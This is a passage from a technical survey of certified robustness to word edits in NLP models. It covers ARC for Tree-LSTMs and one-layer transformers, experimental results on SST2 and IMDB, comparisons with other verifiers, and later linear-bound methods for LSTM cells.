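Bounds on an average lose precision in the same way as bounds on the two directions of a bidirectional LSTM. In the example with two words, changing the first gives the states 1 and 0.5, and changing the second gives 0 and 1, so the average is at most 0.75. But the box for each step is [0, 1], which makes the upper bound on the average 1. Edited strings can also differ in length, so the verifier has to bound the average for each possible length before it joins the results.

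### Splitting the budget in a tree

A Tree-LSTM takes a parse tree as input, so string transformations have to be expressed as edits to the tree. Zhang and colleagues define three such edits. Substitution replaces the word at a leaf with a synonym. Duplication replaces the leaf with a node whose two children both hold the word. Deletion removes a leaf that holds a stop word, and the leaf's sibling takes the place of their parent because an inner node needs two children.

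Subtrees now play the part that prefixes played for the LSTM. Let H(S, u) be the set of states that the network can compute for the subtree below node u when exactly the edits in S happen inside it. The verifier works from the leaves up to the root. At a leaf that holds the word x_u, the sets are

$$\begin{aligned}
H(\varnothing, u) &= \{\mathrm{LSTM}(x_u, h_0)\} \\
H(\text{one substitution}, u) &= \{\mathrm{LSTM}(c, h_0) : c \in f(x_u)\} \\
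H(\text{one duplication}, u) &= \{\mathrm{Tree}(h, h)\}, \quad h = \mathrm{LSTM}(x_u, h_0)
\end{aligned}$$

where Tree is the cell that combines two child states. All other sets at a leaf are empty. Two edits to the same word would overlap, and a leaf whose word has gone has no state.

Now take a node v with children v₁ and v₂. If both children survive, every edit below v belongs to one side or the other. Suppose the edits on the left are S′. Those on the right must then be the rest of S, written S − S′. An edit on one side has no effect on the other, so every possible left state can occur together with every possible right state. Taking all the ways to divide the edits gives the merge rule:

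$$H(S, v) = \bigcup_{S'} \{\, \mathrm{Tree}(h_1, h_2) : h_1 \in H(S', v_1),\; h_2 \in H(S - S', v_2) \,\}.$$

The subtraction works rule by rule:

$$S - S' = \{(T_1, \delta_1 - \delta'_1),\; (T_2, \delta_2 - \delta'_2),\; \dots,\; (T_n, \delta_n - \delta'_n)\}.$$

(The 2021 paper prints δ₂ − δ′₁ in the second entry, which is a misprint. If S contains one deletion and one duplication, and the left side gets the deletion, the right side should get the duplication. The printed formula would leave it with nothing.)

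Deletion needs a further rule for the case where one child disappears altogether. This can happen to a single leaf, but also to a whole phrase if it consists of stop words and the budget is large enough. Let |v₁| be the number of words below v₁, and let D_k stand for exactly k deletions. If all the words below v₁ are stop words and S contains at least |v₁| deletions, the verifier adds the set

$$H(S - D_{|v_1|},\; v_2)$$

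to H(S, v). The right child moves up into its parent's place, and its state becomes the state of v without any cell evaluation. The same rule applies with the two sides exchanged, and if both children consist of stop words, the verifier adds both sets.

The phrase "to the movie" shows how the rules work together. Its tree has the leaf "to" on the left and the phrase "the movie" on the right. The only permitted edit is a single deletion of either "to" or "the". Each leaf's state is its earlier value (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5), and the made-up tree cell adds half the left state to the right state.

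| Node | No deletion | Exactly one deletion |
|---|---|---|
| "to" | 0.1 | none |
| "the" | 0.2 | none |
| "movie" | 0.5 | none |
| "the movie" | 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Root | 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.65 | [0.55, 0.6] |

In "the movie", the deletion removes "the", and "movie" moves up with its state of 0.5. At the root, the merge rule can place one deletion on the right or the left. If it goes on the right, the cell combines "to" with the shortened phrase and gives 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55. If it goes on the left, the merge rule produces nothing, because the leaf "to" has no state after a deletion. The rule for vanishing children covers this case by removing "to", so the phrase "the movie" becomes the whole tree, with the state 0.6. Joining 0.55 and 0.6 gives the box in the table, and joining that with 0.65 gives the final box, [0.55, 0.65].

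The calculation took six cell evaluations, three at the leaves and three at inner nodes. Running the network on the three trees separately would have taken eleven.

### Why trees cost more

Zhang and colleagues give the cost for a tree as

$$O\Big( \mathrm{size} \cdot \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\Big)^2 \Big)$$

cell evaluations. The square comes from the merge rule. For every combination of edits S at a node, the verifier has to try every combination S′ that the left child might have had. A rule with a budget of δ contributes (δ + 1)(δ + 2)/2 pairs of this kind, because a total of d edits can be divided between two sides in d + 1 ways. Two rules with a budget of two each have 9 budget combinations but 36 divisions. With budgets of five there are 36 combinations and 441 divisions.

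For comparison, an LSTM with two rules and budgets of five needs at most 96 updates per word. A sentence can only grow by one untouched word or one edit at a time, so each combination has at most three predecessors. In a tree, both children of a node can be long phrases with several edits each. If the tree is a chain, one child of every node is a single word, which can take at most one edit. This rules out most ways of dividing the edits between the children, and the number of updates per word falls to that of an LSTM.

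The tree version of ARC handles a narrower range of edits than the original. Zhang and colleagues worked out the rules for these three edits, and the merge rule relies on each edit staying within one side of a node. Replacing "this is" with "it's" can involve two words from different branches of the tree, which the merge rule does not cover.

The certificate also applies to the trees that the edits produce from the original parse. A deployed system that parses the edited sentence may get a different tree, even after a single substitution. The certificate does not cover the network's output on that tree.

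### Attention as a recurrence

In a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, each word has three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. The network computes them from the word's embedding. Attention compares the query of word n with the keys of the words it may attend to, and then averages their values with weights that depend on how well the keys match:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \, \frac{e^{q_n k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_n k_j}}.$$

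In a decoder-only transformer such as GPT-3, a word attends only to itself and earlier words, so the state at each position depends only on the prefix. In a bidirectional transformer such as BERT, words also attend to later words, so a prefix has no fixed state that ARC could store.

*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2024) adapts ARC to a one-layer decoder-only transformer and calls the result ARC-Tran.

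One concerns word positions. Because attention itself ignores word order, a transformer adds a vector for the position to each word's embedding. After someone deletes "to" from "to the", the word "the" is in first place and needs the first position vector, although it was the second word of the input. ARC already keeps track of both positions through the indices i and j of H(S, i, j). ARC-Tran therefore computes the input for an untouched word as

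$$e_{i,j} = t_j + p_i,$$

where t_j is the embedding of the j-th original word and p_i is the vector for position i.

The other problem is that attention needs the keys and values of all earlier words. The verifier could store a box for each of them, but memory use would grow by a factor of the sentence length, and the boxes together would cover strings that the budget doesn't permit. Suppose the input is "A B", each word has one synonym ("a" and "b"), and the budget is one substitution. The permitted edited strings are "a B" and "A b". The box for the first key must cover "A" and "a", and the box for the second must cover "B" and "b", so together they also cover "a b", which takes two substitutions.

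Zhang and colleagues avoid the list by computing the average as they go along. Write s_i = q_n k_i for the match between the query and the i-th key. Let g_i be the logarithm of the total weight of the first i words, and f_i the weighted average of their values. The calculation starts with g₁ = s₁ and f₁ = v₁ and continues with

$$\begin{aligned}
g_i &= \log\big(e^{g_{i-1}} + e^{s_i}\big) \\
f_i &= \sigma(s_i - g_{i-1})\, v_i + \sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)\, f_{i-1}
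\end{aligned}$$

The two σ terms are the new word's and the earlier words' shares of the total weight, so they add up to 1. After the last word, f_n equals the attention formula exactly. For example, three words might have weights 1, 3 and 4 and values 2, 6 and 1. After two words, the total weight is 4 and the average is (1 · 2 + 3 · 6)/4 = 5. The third word has half of the new total weight, so the average becomes 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 5 = 3. The attention formula also gives (1 · 2 + 3 · 6 + 4 · 1)/8 = 3.

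Each step now depends only on the previous one, as ARC requires. The pair (g, f) replaces the LSTM's state, with g as one recurrent layer and f as a second layer that uses it. Unlike in an ordinary recurrent network, every s_i contains the query of the last word, so the verifier needs that query, or a box around it, before it processes the first word. If an edit can change the last word, the uncertainty about the query affects every step.

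### Keeping the averages tight

The update for f has the same shape as that of the gated recurrent unit, so plain interval rules overestimate its range in the same way. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the update in two further ways,

$$\begin{aligned}
f_i &= f_{i-1} + (v_i - f_{i-1})\,\sigma(s_i - g_{i-1}) \\
f_i &= v_i + (f_{i-1} - v_i)\,\sigma(g_{i-1} - s_i)
\end{aligned}$$

compute an interval from each, and keep only the part that the two have in common. This is sound because the true value lies in both.

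Suppose the new word's value is 1, the old average lies in [0, 1], and each share lies in [0.2, 0.8], so the true result lies in [0.2, 1]. The original update gives [0.2, 1.6], the first rewritten form gives [0, 1.8], and the second gives [0.2, 1]. The second form is exact whenever the new value is known, as it is for a word that no edit has touched. Most words in a lightly edited sentence are untouched, so this should help at most steps. When both the new value and the old average are uncertain, neither rewritten form is exact.

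### Results on SST2

Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype on SST2 with up to two duplications and up to two synonym substitutions. The transformer had one layer with two attention heads, which run in parallel with separate queries, keys and values. Two further layers turned its final state into a prediction. The table gives percentages of the test set.

| Training | Accuracy on unedited text | Certified accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy |
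|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9 | 9.1 | 63.3 |
| Data augmentation | 80.5 | 9.0 | 67.3 |
| HotFlip | 79.8 | 14.2 | 71.2 |
| ARC-Tran | 79.2 | 64.8 | 72.7 |

Training on the bound lowered accuracy on unedited text by less than one point. It mainly helped by letting the verifier certify far more sentences. HotFlip training made the network almost as robust, with an exhaustive accuracy only 1.5 points lower, but the verifier could certify just 14.2% of the sentences. Even after certified training, about 8% of the test sentences were robust but uncertified.

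On the same edits, the transformer's exhaustive accuracy is almost nine points higher than the 2021 LSTM's. Its certified accuracy is also higher, although the LSTM is slightly more accurate on unedited text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that transformers may be more robust or easier to verify. The transformer already leads by about eight points in exhaustive accuracy after ordinary training, so certified training can explain very little of the difference in robustness. The comparison covers only one small network of each kind on one data set, so it is hard to say how far this generalises.

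*STR-Cert* (2024), which describes certificates for networks that read text in images, gives some independent support for the idea that transformers are easier to verify. According to the paper, verifiers unroll an LSTM into a much deeper network, in which losses of precision compound, whereas a transformer that predicts all the characters in parallel gets no deeper as the text gets longer.

That explanation does not carry over directly to ARC-Tran, which computes attention as a chain with one step per word. Each step takes a weighted average, coordinate by coordinate, and, unlike an LSTM step, applies no weight matrix to the previous result. Rotation therefore cannot widen the bounds as it does in an ordinary recurrent network, but uncertainty about the attention weights can still loosen them.

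### From one layer to many

The prototype leaves out layer normalisation, a step in standard transformers that rescales each state, because Zhang and colleagues had not yet worked out an interval version of it. It supports duplications and synonyms but not deletions. It is also slow for a transformer, because the recurrence processes the words one at a time, whereas graphics processors normally compute attention with a few large matrix multiplications. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing intervals with zonotopes, which could represent the constraint that the two shares add up to 1.

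The restriction to one layer is harder to remove, and large language models have dozens of layers. The second layer's keys and values depend on the first layer's output at every word. Each output has its own query and so needs its own chain of updates, and the verifier can no longer summarise the earlier words in a single pair (g, f).

Work on transformers with a fixed number of words has improved the bounds for attention. The match between a query and a key is a sum of products, and when an edit affects both vectors, interval arithmetic bounds those products loosely. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) enclose these products between linear functions with adjustable parameters in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*. They report that this verifies many instances that earlier methods could not, and that its intervals are tighter than those of the best previous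 method, especially in deeper networks.

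## What the trained models could be certified for

ARC is sound for every LSTM, but how often it produces a certificate depends on the network. Zhang and colleagues measured this in 2021 on three film-review datasets, IMDB, SST2 and SST. SST has sentences like those in SST2 but adds parse trees and uses five grades of sentiment instead of two labels. The networks had 100-dimensional hidden states and memory cells, which is tiny by current standards, so the results are mainly a historical record of what interval bounds could do for recurrent networks.

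The main experiments used three rules: delete a stop word, duplicate any word, and replace a word with a synonym. Each specification combined two of these rules and allowed each to be applied up to twice. The table shows results for LSTMs on SST2. Each cell gives, in per cent, accuracy on unedited sentences, accuracy under the HotFlip attack, exhaustive accuracy and certified accuracy. The certified figures for duplications with synonyms come from Zhang's dissertation, which corrects the 2021 figures.

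| Training | Deletions, synonyms | Duplications, synonyms | Deletions, duplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 / 71.9 / 68.9 / 4.6 | 84.6 / 64.0 / 55.1 / 0.6 | 84.6 / 73.7 / 65.2 / 1.2 |
| Random edits | 84.0 / 77.0 / 74.4 / 5.5 | 84.7 / 70.2 / 61.5 / 0.4 | 84.5 / 75.4 / 68.3 / 0.4 |
| HotFlip | 84.0 / 78.7 / 74.6 / 4.3 | 82.5 / 75.9 / 62.0 / 0.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 / 68.7 / 0.0 |
| ARC | 82.5 / 77.8 / 77.0 / 72.5 | 80.2 / 70.0 / 64.0 / 58.7 | 82.6 / 78.6 / 74.6 / 69.4 |

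With deletions and synonyms, ARC training raised certified accuracy from 4.6% to 72.5%, while accuracy on unedited sentences fell from 84.6% to 82.5%. Exhaustive accuracy rose much less, from 68.9% to 77.0%. Training therefore improved ARC's ability to prove robustness far more than it improved the network's robustness. Of the sentences on which the network was robust, ARC certified about 7% after ordinary training and 94% after ARC training.

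HotFlip training made the LSTM almost as robust, with an exhaustive accuracy of 74.6%, but ARC certified only 4.3% of the sentences. ARC's bounds are thus far too loose for most of these LSTMs, including robust ones, and become tight only when training has adapted the network to them. Running ARC on an already trained LSTM will therefore reveal very little about whether it is robust.

The gain in robustness is modest but consistent. ARC training had the highest exhaustive accuracy in all ten combinations of network and specification that Zhang and colleagues tried. Its average lead over HotFlip training was 3.6 percentage points for LSTMs, 6.7 for Tree-LSTMs and 10.4 for bidirectional LSTMs. The consistency matters because they report a single figure for each setting, and with 1,821 test sentences, sampling error alone is about one percentage point. A lead of 2.4 points over HotFlip training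 would not mean much by itself.

The lead for bidirectional LSTMs is so large partly because HotFlip training lowered their exhaustive accuracy. With deletions and duplications, exhaustive accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.7%, even though accuracy under HotFlip attack rose from 72.5% to 79.1%. For almost a quarter of the test sentences, the attack missed an edit that would have fooled the HotFlip-trained model.

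Zhang and colleagues also tested their specification for film reviews, which combines rules for stock phrases and punctuation with the synonym rule. For example, "this is" may become "it's", and "the movie" may become "this film". ARC training gave 74.2% certified and 77.1% exhaustive accuracy. On unedited sentences, accuracy was 82.3% with ARC training, almost three points higher than with HotFlip training.

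Even the ordinarily trained LSTM reached a certified accuracy of 21.0% on this specification, far higher than on the others, probably because many sentences contain none of the stock phrases, so ARC has little to bound except the synonyms.

### Why the Tree-LSTMs did worse

After ARC training, bidirectional LSTMs gave much the same results as ordinary LSTMs, but Tree-LSTMs had certified accuracies of only 17.1% to 30.9%. The table cells give accuracy on unedited sentences, exhaustive accuracy and certified accuracy.

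| Network | Deletions, synonyms | Duplications, synonyms | Deletions, duplications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 83.5 / 77.5 / 70.9 | 80.2 / 66.4 / 59.8 | 82.6 / 71.8 / 66.2 |
| Tree-LSTM | 46.4 / 41.9 / 30.9 | 46.1 / 37.6 / 17.1 | 46.5 / 40.0 / 19.2 |

Much of the difference comes from the task. The Tree-LSTM has to distinguish neighbouring grades of sentiment, and even after ordinary training it labelled only 50.3% of the unedited sentences correctly, so the rest could not be certified.

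Exhaustive accuracy helps separate the difficulty of the task from the looseness of the bounds. With deletions and synonyms, the LSTM's certified accuracy is 41.6 points higher than the Tree-LSTM's, but its exhaustive accuracy is also 35.1 points higher. The Tree-LSTM's looser bounds account for the remaining 6.5 points.

When the specification included duplications, about 20% of the test sentences were robust but uncertified for the Tree-LSTM, compared with about 5% for the LSTM.

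This is slightly surprising, because the path from a word to the root of a parse tree is usually shorter than the path through the rest of the sentence, which should help keep the intervals narrow. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the result. One plausible cause is that the bound had much less weight in the Tree-LSTM's training, so training did less to keep the intervals narrow. Another is that the cell adds two gated memories at every inner node, both of which may be uncertain. With five labels, the right score also has to stay above four others, instead of one, throughout the final box. The experiments do not show how much each cause contributes.

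### The correction for duplications

The 2021 verifier allowed some strings with three duplications when the budget was two. Zhang used better code in his dissertation to recompute certified accuracy for LSTMs on duplications and synonyms. The other accuracies are identical to those of 2021, so he evidently re-verified the old networks instead of training new ones.

| Training | Certified, 2021 | Certified, corrected |
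|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Random edits | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| HotFlip | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ARC on duplications, search on synonyms | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| ARC on synonyms, search on duplications | 48.8 | 54.2 |
| ARC on both | 55.4 | 58.7 |

For the network with full ARC training, the share of sentences that were robust but uncertified fell from 8.6% to 5.3%. The extra strings therefore accounted for more than a third of the apparent looseness of the interval bounds.

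The dissertation does not apply the correction everywhere. Its comparison with A3T still gives 55.4%, and it still gives the average certified accuracy over all ten ARC-trained networks as 53.6%, when it should now be 53.9%. The figures for deletions with duplications are also the same as in 2021, and may be slightly too low if they came from the same duplication code.

### Bounding only some of the edits

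The two mixed rows in the last table show results for hybrids of ARC and A3T. During training, these hybrids use ARC's bounds for one kind of edit and try every possibility for the other. Unlike A3T, they work on LSTMs and can bound edits that change a sentence's length.

The hybrid that bounded only duplications was the most robust network on this specification, with an exhaustive accuracy of 66.7%, compared with 64.0% for full ARC training. It was also more accurate on unedited sentences, at 82.6% against 80.2%. But ARC could certify only 16.8% of the test sentences for the hybrid, and full ARC training produced the most certificates.

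When deletions replaced duplications in the specification, full ARC training did best, with an exhaustive accuracy of 77.0% and a certified accuracy of 72.5%. The hybrid that bounded only synonyms came close, at 75.8% and 71.1%. The hybrid that bounded only deletions had an exhaustive accuracy of 68.6%, slightly below ordinary training, and a certified accuracy of 15.1%. On both specifications, a network had to train on the synonym boxes before ARC could certify many sentences. Whether training bounded the other edits or searched through them mattered much less.

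### Larger budgets

Zhang and colleagues also tested how certified accuracy changes with the budget. They allowed between one and five duplications and as many synonyms, without retraining the LSTM they had trained for two of each. These results are from the 2021 paper, which used the old duplication code, so the certified accuracies are probably too low. The dissertation corrects only the value for a budget of two, from 55.4% to 58.7%.

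| Budget for each rule | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 71.2 | 70.0 | 68.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Exhaustive accuracy | 67.3 | 64.0 | 61.9 | – | – |
| Certified accuracy | 63.7 | 55.4 | 49.5 | 45.0 | 41.7 |

At a budget of five, the largest perturbation space contained about 10¹⁰ strings, and ARC still certified 41.7% of the sentences. Exhaustive accuracy took too much computation to measure beyond a budget of three. At a budget of five, it must lie between the certified 41.7% and the 61.9% measured at a budget of three, because a larger budget allows every string that a smaller one does.

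As the budget rose from one to three, certified accuracy fell by 14.2 points but exhaustive accuracy fell by only 5.4. Most of the decline in certified accuracy is therefore due to looser bounds, and in part to the duplication error, rather than to sentences on which the network stops being robust. Training for a larger budget might have reduced this decline.

Certified accuracy fell much less with deletions than with duplications. For the LSTM trained on two deletions and two synonyms, it fell from 75.2% at a deletion budget of one to 72.2% at a budget of three. Any word can be duplicated, but only stop words can be deleted, and a short sentence may contain only one or two of them, so a larger deletion budget often adds few strings or none.

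### Comparisons with other methods

ARC comes out ahead in most of the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made, but nearly all of them have some problem of fairness.

ARC's speed advantage is largest over POPQORN, which bounds an LSTM's non-linear operations between sloping planes. On the first 100 sentences of SST2, with up to three synonym substitutions, ARC took 0.17 seconds per sentence and POPQORN took 12.7 minutes. ARC certified more of the sentences than POPQORN for an ARC-trained LSTM (67% against 22%), but fewer for an ordinarily trained one (5% against 28%).

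POPQORN had to certify a much larger region than ARC did. It accepts only a ball around an embedding, not a set of words, so Zhang and colleagues set the radius to the largest distance between a word and any of its synonyms, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in all coordinates. If a word is at (0, 0) and its only synonym is at (1, 1), the distance is 2. A ball of that radius, using the same distance measure, has eight times the area of the smallest box around the two points, and it also extends in the direction opposite to the synonym.

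POPQORN also crashed on 45% of the sentences for the ARC-trained network and on 1% for the ordinarily trained one, and these crashes count as failures to certify. For the ordinarily trained network, POPQORN certified more than five times as many sentences as ARC, despite the larger region. This suggests that POPQORN's bounds are much tighter than ARC's when training has not adapted the network to intervals.

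For substitutions in IMDB reviews, Zhang and colleagues compared ARC with two other ways of training a bidirectional LSTM. One was the certified training of Jia and colleagues. The other was ASCC, published by Dong and colleagues in 2021, which uses gradients to look for the most harmful point in the convex hull of each word's synonyms and provides no certificates. Zhang and colleagues verified all the networks with ARC. The table gives accuracy on unedited reviews, exhaustive accuracy and certified accuracy.

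| Training | One substitution | Two substitutions |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 76.8 / 71.0 / 67.0 | 76.8 / 68.3 / 64.8 |
| ASCC | 82.8 / 81.5 / 0.0 | 82.8 / 80.8 / 0.0 |
| ARC | 87.7 / 82.6 / 77.8 | 86.3 / 78.2 / 71.0 |

The method of Jia and colleagues trains a network against an adversary who can replace every word at once. This tends to lower accuracy, and a test with one or two substitutions doesn't measure the added protection against more substitutions. ARC trained a separate network for each number of substitutions allowed. Its advantage comes almost entirely from higher accuracy on unedited reviews, since allowing two substitutions lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 8.1 points for ARC's network and 8.5 for Jia and colleagues' network.

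ASCC also trains for unlimited substitutions, and it normally adjusts the word embeddings during training, which Zhang and colleagues did not allow. Even so, its exhaustive accuracy for two substitutions was 80.8%, compared with 78.2% for ARC's network. ASCC's accuracy fell by only 0.7 points between one substitution and two, so its lead might well grow if more substitutions were allowed. ARC could not certify any review for the ASCC network, although the network was robust on four fifths of them. ASCC was therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wanted a robust network and did not need proofs.

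The convolutional network of Huang and colleagues had much lower certified accuracy than ARC's LSTM on SST2 with up to three substitutions, 44.5% against 73.3%. Both the networks and the verifiers differ in this comparison, and Zhang and colleagues took the older figures from the original paper instead of repeating the experiment. The two networks were almost equally robust, with exhaustive accuracies of 76.5% and 77.9%, so ARC's advantage is almost entirely in how much robustness it can prove. (Zhang and colleagues give the difference in exhaustive accuracy as 3.4 points, but their figures differ by 1.4.)

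The comparison with A3T also involves different architectures. ARC's LSTM had an exhaustive accuracy of 77.0% for deletions and synonyms and 64.0% for duplications and synonyms, compared with 70.2% and 57.7% for a convolutional network trained with the version of A3T that searches with HotFlip. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that the version with explicit search reaches 71.2% and 62.7%, which reduces ARC's lead on duplications and synonyms from 6.3 points to 1.3.

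The LSTM was also more robust before any special training. On duplications and synonyms, A3T with explicit search raised the convolutional network's exhaustive accuracy by 14.8 points over ordinary training, while ARC raised the LSTM's by 8.9. This comparison therefore does not show that ARC is the better way to train a robust network, though ARC has the advantage that it can certify the result.

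SAFER, which Ye and colleagues introduced in 2020, samples randomly edited copies of a text, so its certificates are statistical. On IMDB, with up to two substitutions from SAFER's own synonym sets, SAFER certified 86.7% of the reviews for an ARC-trained network, while ARC certified 79.6%.

The gap grows to about ten points if each method gets a network that suits it, as it would in practice. Someone planning to use SAFER would choose the network trained on randomly edited examples, on which SAFER certified 89.7% and ARC 0.1%.

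Zhang and colleagues consider the two accuracies incomparable because SAFER's guarantee is only statistical. They set its significance level to 1%, so it may occasionally certify a review on which the model is not robust. SAFER also needs thousands of random samples per review and covers only substitutions.

### Do the edits preserve the meaning?

All these results assume that the permitted edits leave the correct label unchanged. Some edited sentences, such as the one about "pretty pretty dicey" material, are odd enough to raise doubts about this. Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave "a dreaming casting of solid female talent" as a permitted version of "a dream cast of solid female talent". *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) notes that edits can make a text less natural and that people notice them more easily than small changes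 to an image.

A certificate covers all the natural sentences that the transformations can produce, so also covering unnatural ones does not weaken it. But a network counts as non-robust on a sentence even if it fails only on a version that nobody would write, so exhaustive accuracy may understate how well it handles realistic edits. Training on such versions may also reduce accuracy on normal text for little benefit.

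Edits that change the correct label are a more serious problem, because a certificate then guarantees a wrong answer. Even seemingly harmless rules can cause this. ARC may delete stop words, including "a", which turns the praise in "the film has a few good jokes" into a complaint, "the film has few good jokes".

ARC does not prescribe any particular edits, so a user worried about "a few" can write a rule that matches "a" together with the next word and makes an exception for "few". The film review specification shows that people can write rules for a particular kind of text, although it also includes the general synonym rule.

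This is a good defence of the method, but it's still unclear what the published percentages mean. They depend mostly on general rules for stop words, duplications and synonyms, and Zhang and colleagues do not report asking people whether the edited sentences kept their labels. Nobody knows how many of the certificates cover an edited sentence whose correct label differs from the original's.

### Later assessments

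Nobody outside the original group seems to have published a replication of these experiments, although Zhang and colleagues released their code, training scripts and trained models. The known correction to the results came from Zhang himself.

*Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge* (2022) argues that verification techniques for language work only for specific architectures, edits or tasks, while those for images apply much more generally. It describes ARC as a tool for word substitution, omitting the deletions and duplications that set ARC apart from earlier methods. But the general criticism is fair, since ARC's experiments cover only recurrent networks that judge the sentiment of film reviews.

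*STR-Cert* gives some reason to doubt that certification would scale to larger recurrent networks. It concerns changes to images of text, not edits to the text itself, so its results do not apply directly to ARC. For its two LSTM-based models, the share of certified predictions dropped sharply once the predicted text was longer than nine characters. The model with two LSTM layers was difficult to certify on texts of 11 characters or more. Practical text recognition systems often use several bidirectional LSTM layers, which *STR-Cert* describes as extremely challenging, if not infeasible, to certify with the methods available in 2024.

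## 2019–2026: Tighter bounds for LSTM cells

For an ordinarily trained LSTM, POPQORN certified many more sentences than ARC. POPQORN uses linear bounds, which record how one quantity in a network depends on others, whereas ARC uses intervals, which discard that information. Researchers have been improving linear bounds for LSTMs since 2019. Nearly all of this work certifies robustness to small numeric changes to the input rather than to string edits, but ARC could in principle use the same kinds of bounds.

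### A surface between two planes

The products in an LSTM are the hardest operations to bound. Let x be the output gate's value before σ is applied, and let y be the memory. Each coordinate of the hidden state is then σ(x)·tanh(y). Over a rectangle of possible values for x and y, the graph of this function is a curved surface, and the verifier looks for one plane below it and one above:

$$A_l x + B_l y + C_l \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; A_u x + B_u y + C_u.$$

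Suppose x and y both lie in [−1, 1]. The interval rules put the product in [−0.557, 0.557]. The following planes also enclose it:

$$-0.08x + 0.3y - 0.177 \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; 0.08x + 0.3y + 0.177.$$

The planes are 0.354 apart on average, less than a third of the interval's width of 1.114. On their own, they don't narrow the product's range, because their extreme values over the rectangle are also ±0.557. They help when a later step combines the product with y. If that step subtracts 0.3y, the interval rules give [−0.857, 0.857], while the planes give [−0.257, 0.257] because the 0.3y cancels.

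The memory update contains two more products, σ(x)·tanh(y) for the input gate and the candidate, and σ(x)·y for the forget gate and the old memory. Once planes bound every non-linear operation, the verifier works backwards from the label scores, substituting one linear bound into the next until the bounds depend only on the input. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose the planes.

### From searched planes to zonotopes

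Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, find the planes by gradient-based optimisation. After the backward substitution, each input vector x contributes a term w·x to the bound. If x may move anywhere within a distance ε of its original value x₀, the largest value of this term is

$$w \cdot x_0 + \varepsilon\, \lVert w \rVert_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1,$$

where p is the norm that measures the distance. For w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the second part is 0.5 for ordinary Euclidean distance. It is 0.7 if each coordinate may change by up to 0.1 independently, which is the case p = ∞.

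The usual measure of success is the certified radius, the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that the label stays the same. Ko and colleagues concentrated on changes to the input at one time step, which is a single word in text or a single frame in other kinds of data. The search for planes is slow, which helps to explain why POPQORN needed minutes per sentence while ARC needed a fraction of a second.

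In 2021, Du, Ji and colleagues, in *Cert-RNN*, replaced the search with formulas. They worked through the possible ranges of x and y case by case and derived the bounding planes for each. Their method describes sets of states by zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of all points

$$z = \alpha_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i\, \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \in [-1, 1],$$

where α₀ is the centre, the other α's are fixed vectors and the η's are noise terms that vary independently. Two coordinates that contain the same noise term vary together. If a = 0.5 + 0.5η₁, for example, then a − a is exactly 0, whereas intervals give [−1, 1]. Weighted sums are exact too, so the 45-degree rotation that widens a box by a factor of √2 at every step merely turns a zonotope.

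Products are not exact. For these, Cert-RNN uses two parallel planes, ax + by + C₁ and ax + by + C₂, and covers the gap between them with a new noise term:

$$a x + b y + \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2} + \frac{C_2 - C_1}{2}\, \eta_{\text{new}}.$$

In the example above, 0.3y + 0.257·η_new is a valid description of σ(x)·tanh(y). The planes have to be parallel, so the gap between them is 0.514 everywhere instead of 0.354 on average.

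Du and colleagues tested eight plain recurrent networks and nine LSTMs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which the networks read as sequences. For each of three further tasks (judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments and detecting malicious web addresses), they tested one plain recurrent network and one LSTM. In the main tests, each coordinate of one frame could change by up to ε. For a two-layer recurrent network with 32 hidden units per layer, the certified radius was on average 1.86 times POPQORN's. For a one-layer LSTM with 32 units, the average running time fell from 46.78 minutes to 2.66. (That is a factor of about 18, although the paper also gives it as 23.)

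### Planes that need not be parallel

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces PROVER, which drops the requirement that the planes be parallel. PROVER extends DeepPoly, a method for feed-forward networks that stores an interval and two linear bounds for every quantity. Researchers call such bounds polyhedral because linear inequalities define a polyhedron.

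PROVER chooses the lower plane by minimising its total vertical distance from the surface over the rectangle B,

$$\min_{A_l, B_l, C_l} \int_{B} \big( \sigma(x)\tanh(y) - (A_l x + B_l y + C_l) \big)\, dx\, dy,$$

on condition that it never rises above the surface. It finds the upper plane in the same way. To turn this into a linear programme, which standard solvers handle quickly, PROVER replaces the rectangle with a sample of points. A plane that lies below the surface at every sampled point may still cut through it somewhere else, so PROVER then checks for intersections and shifts the plane if necessary. If it skipped this step, it could issue false certificates.

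The plane closest to one surface is not always best for the whole network, so PROVER can compute several candidate planes and use a weighted average of them. It adjusts the weights by gradient descent until it certifies the input or runs out of time. A weighted average of valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the weights affect only precision.

### Changing every input at once

A certificate for changes to any one word does not cover two words that change together. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) therefore lets every frame change by up to ε at the same time. A certificate for this larger set also covers changes to a single frame. The larger set is harder to certify because more uncertainty in the input means enclosing a longer stretch of each curve, and a long stretch is further from a straight line than a short one.

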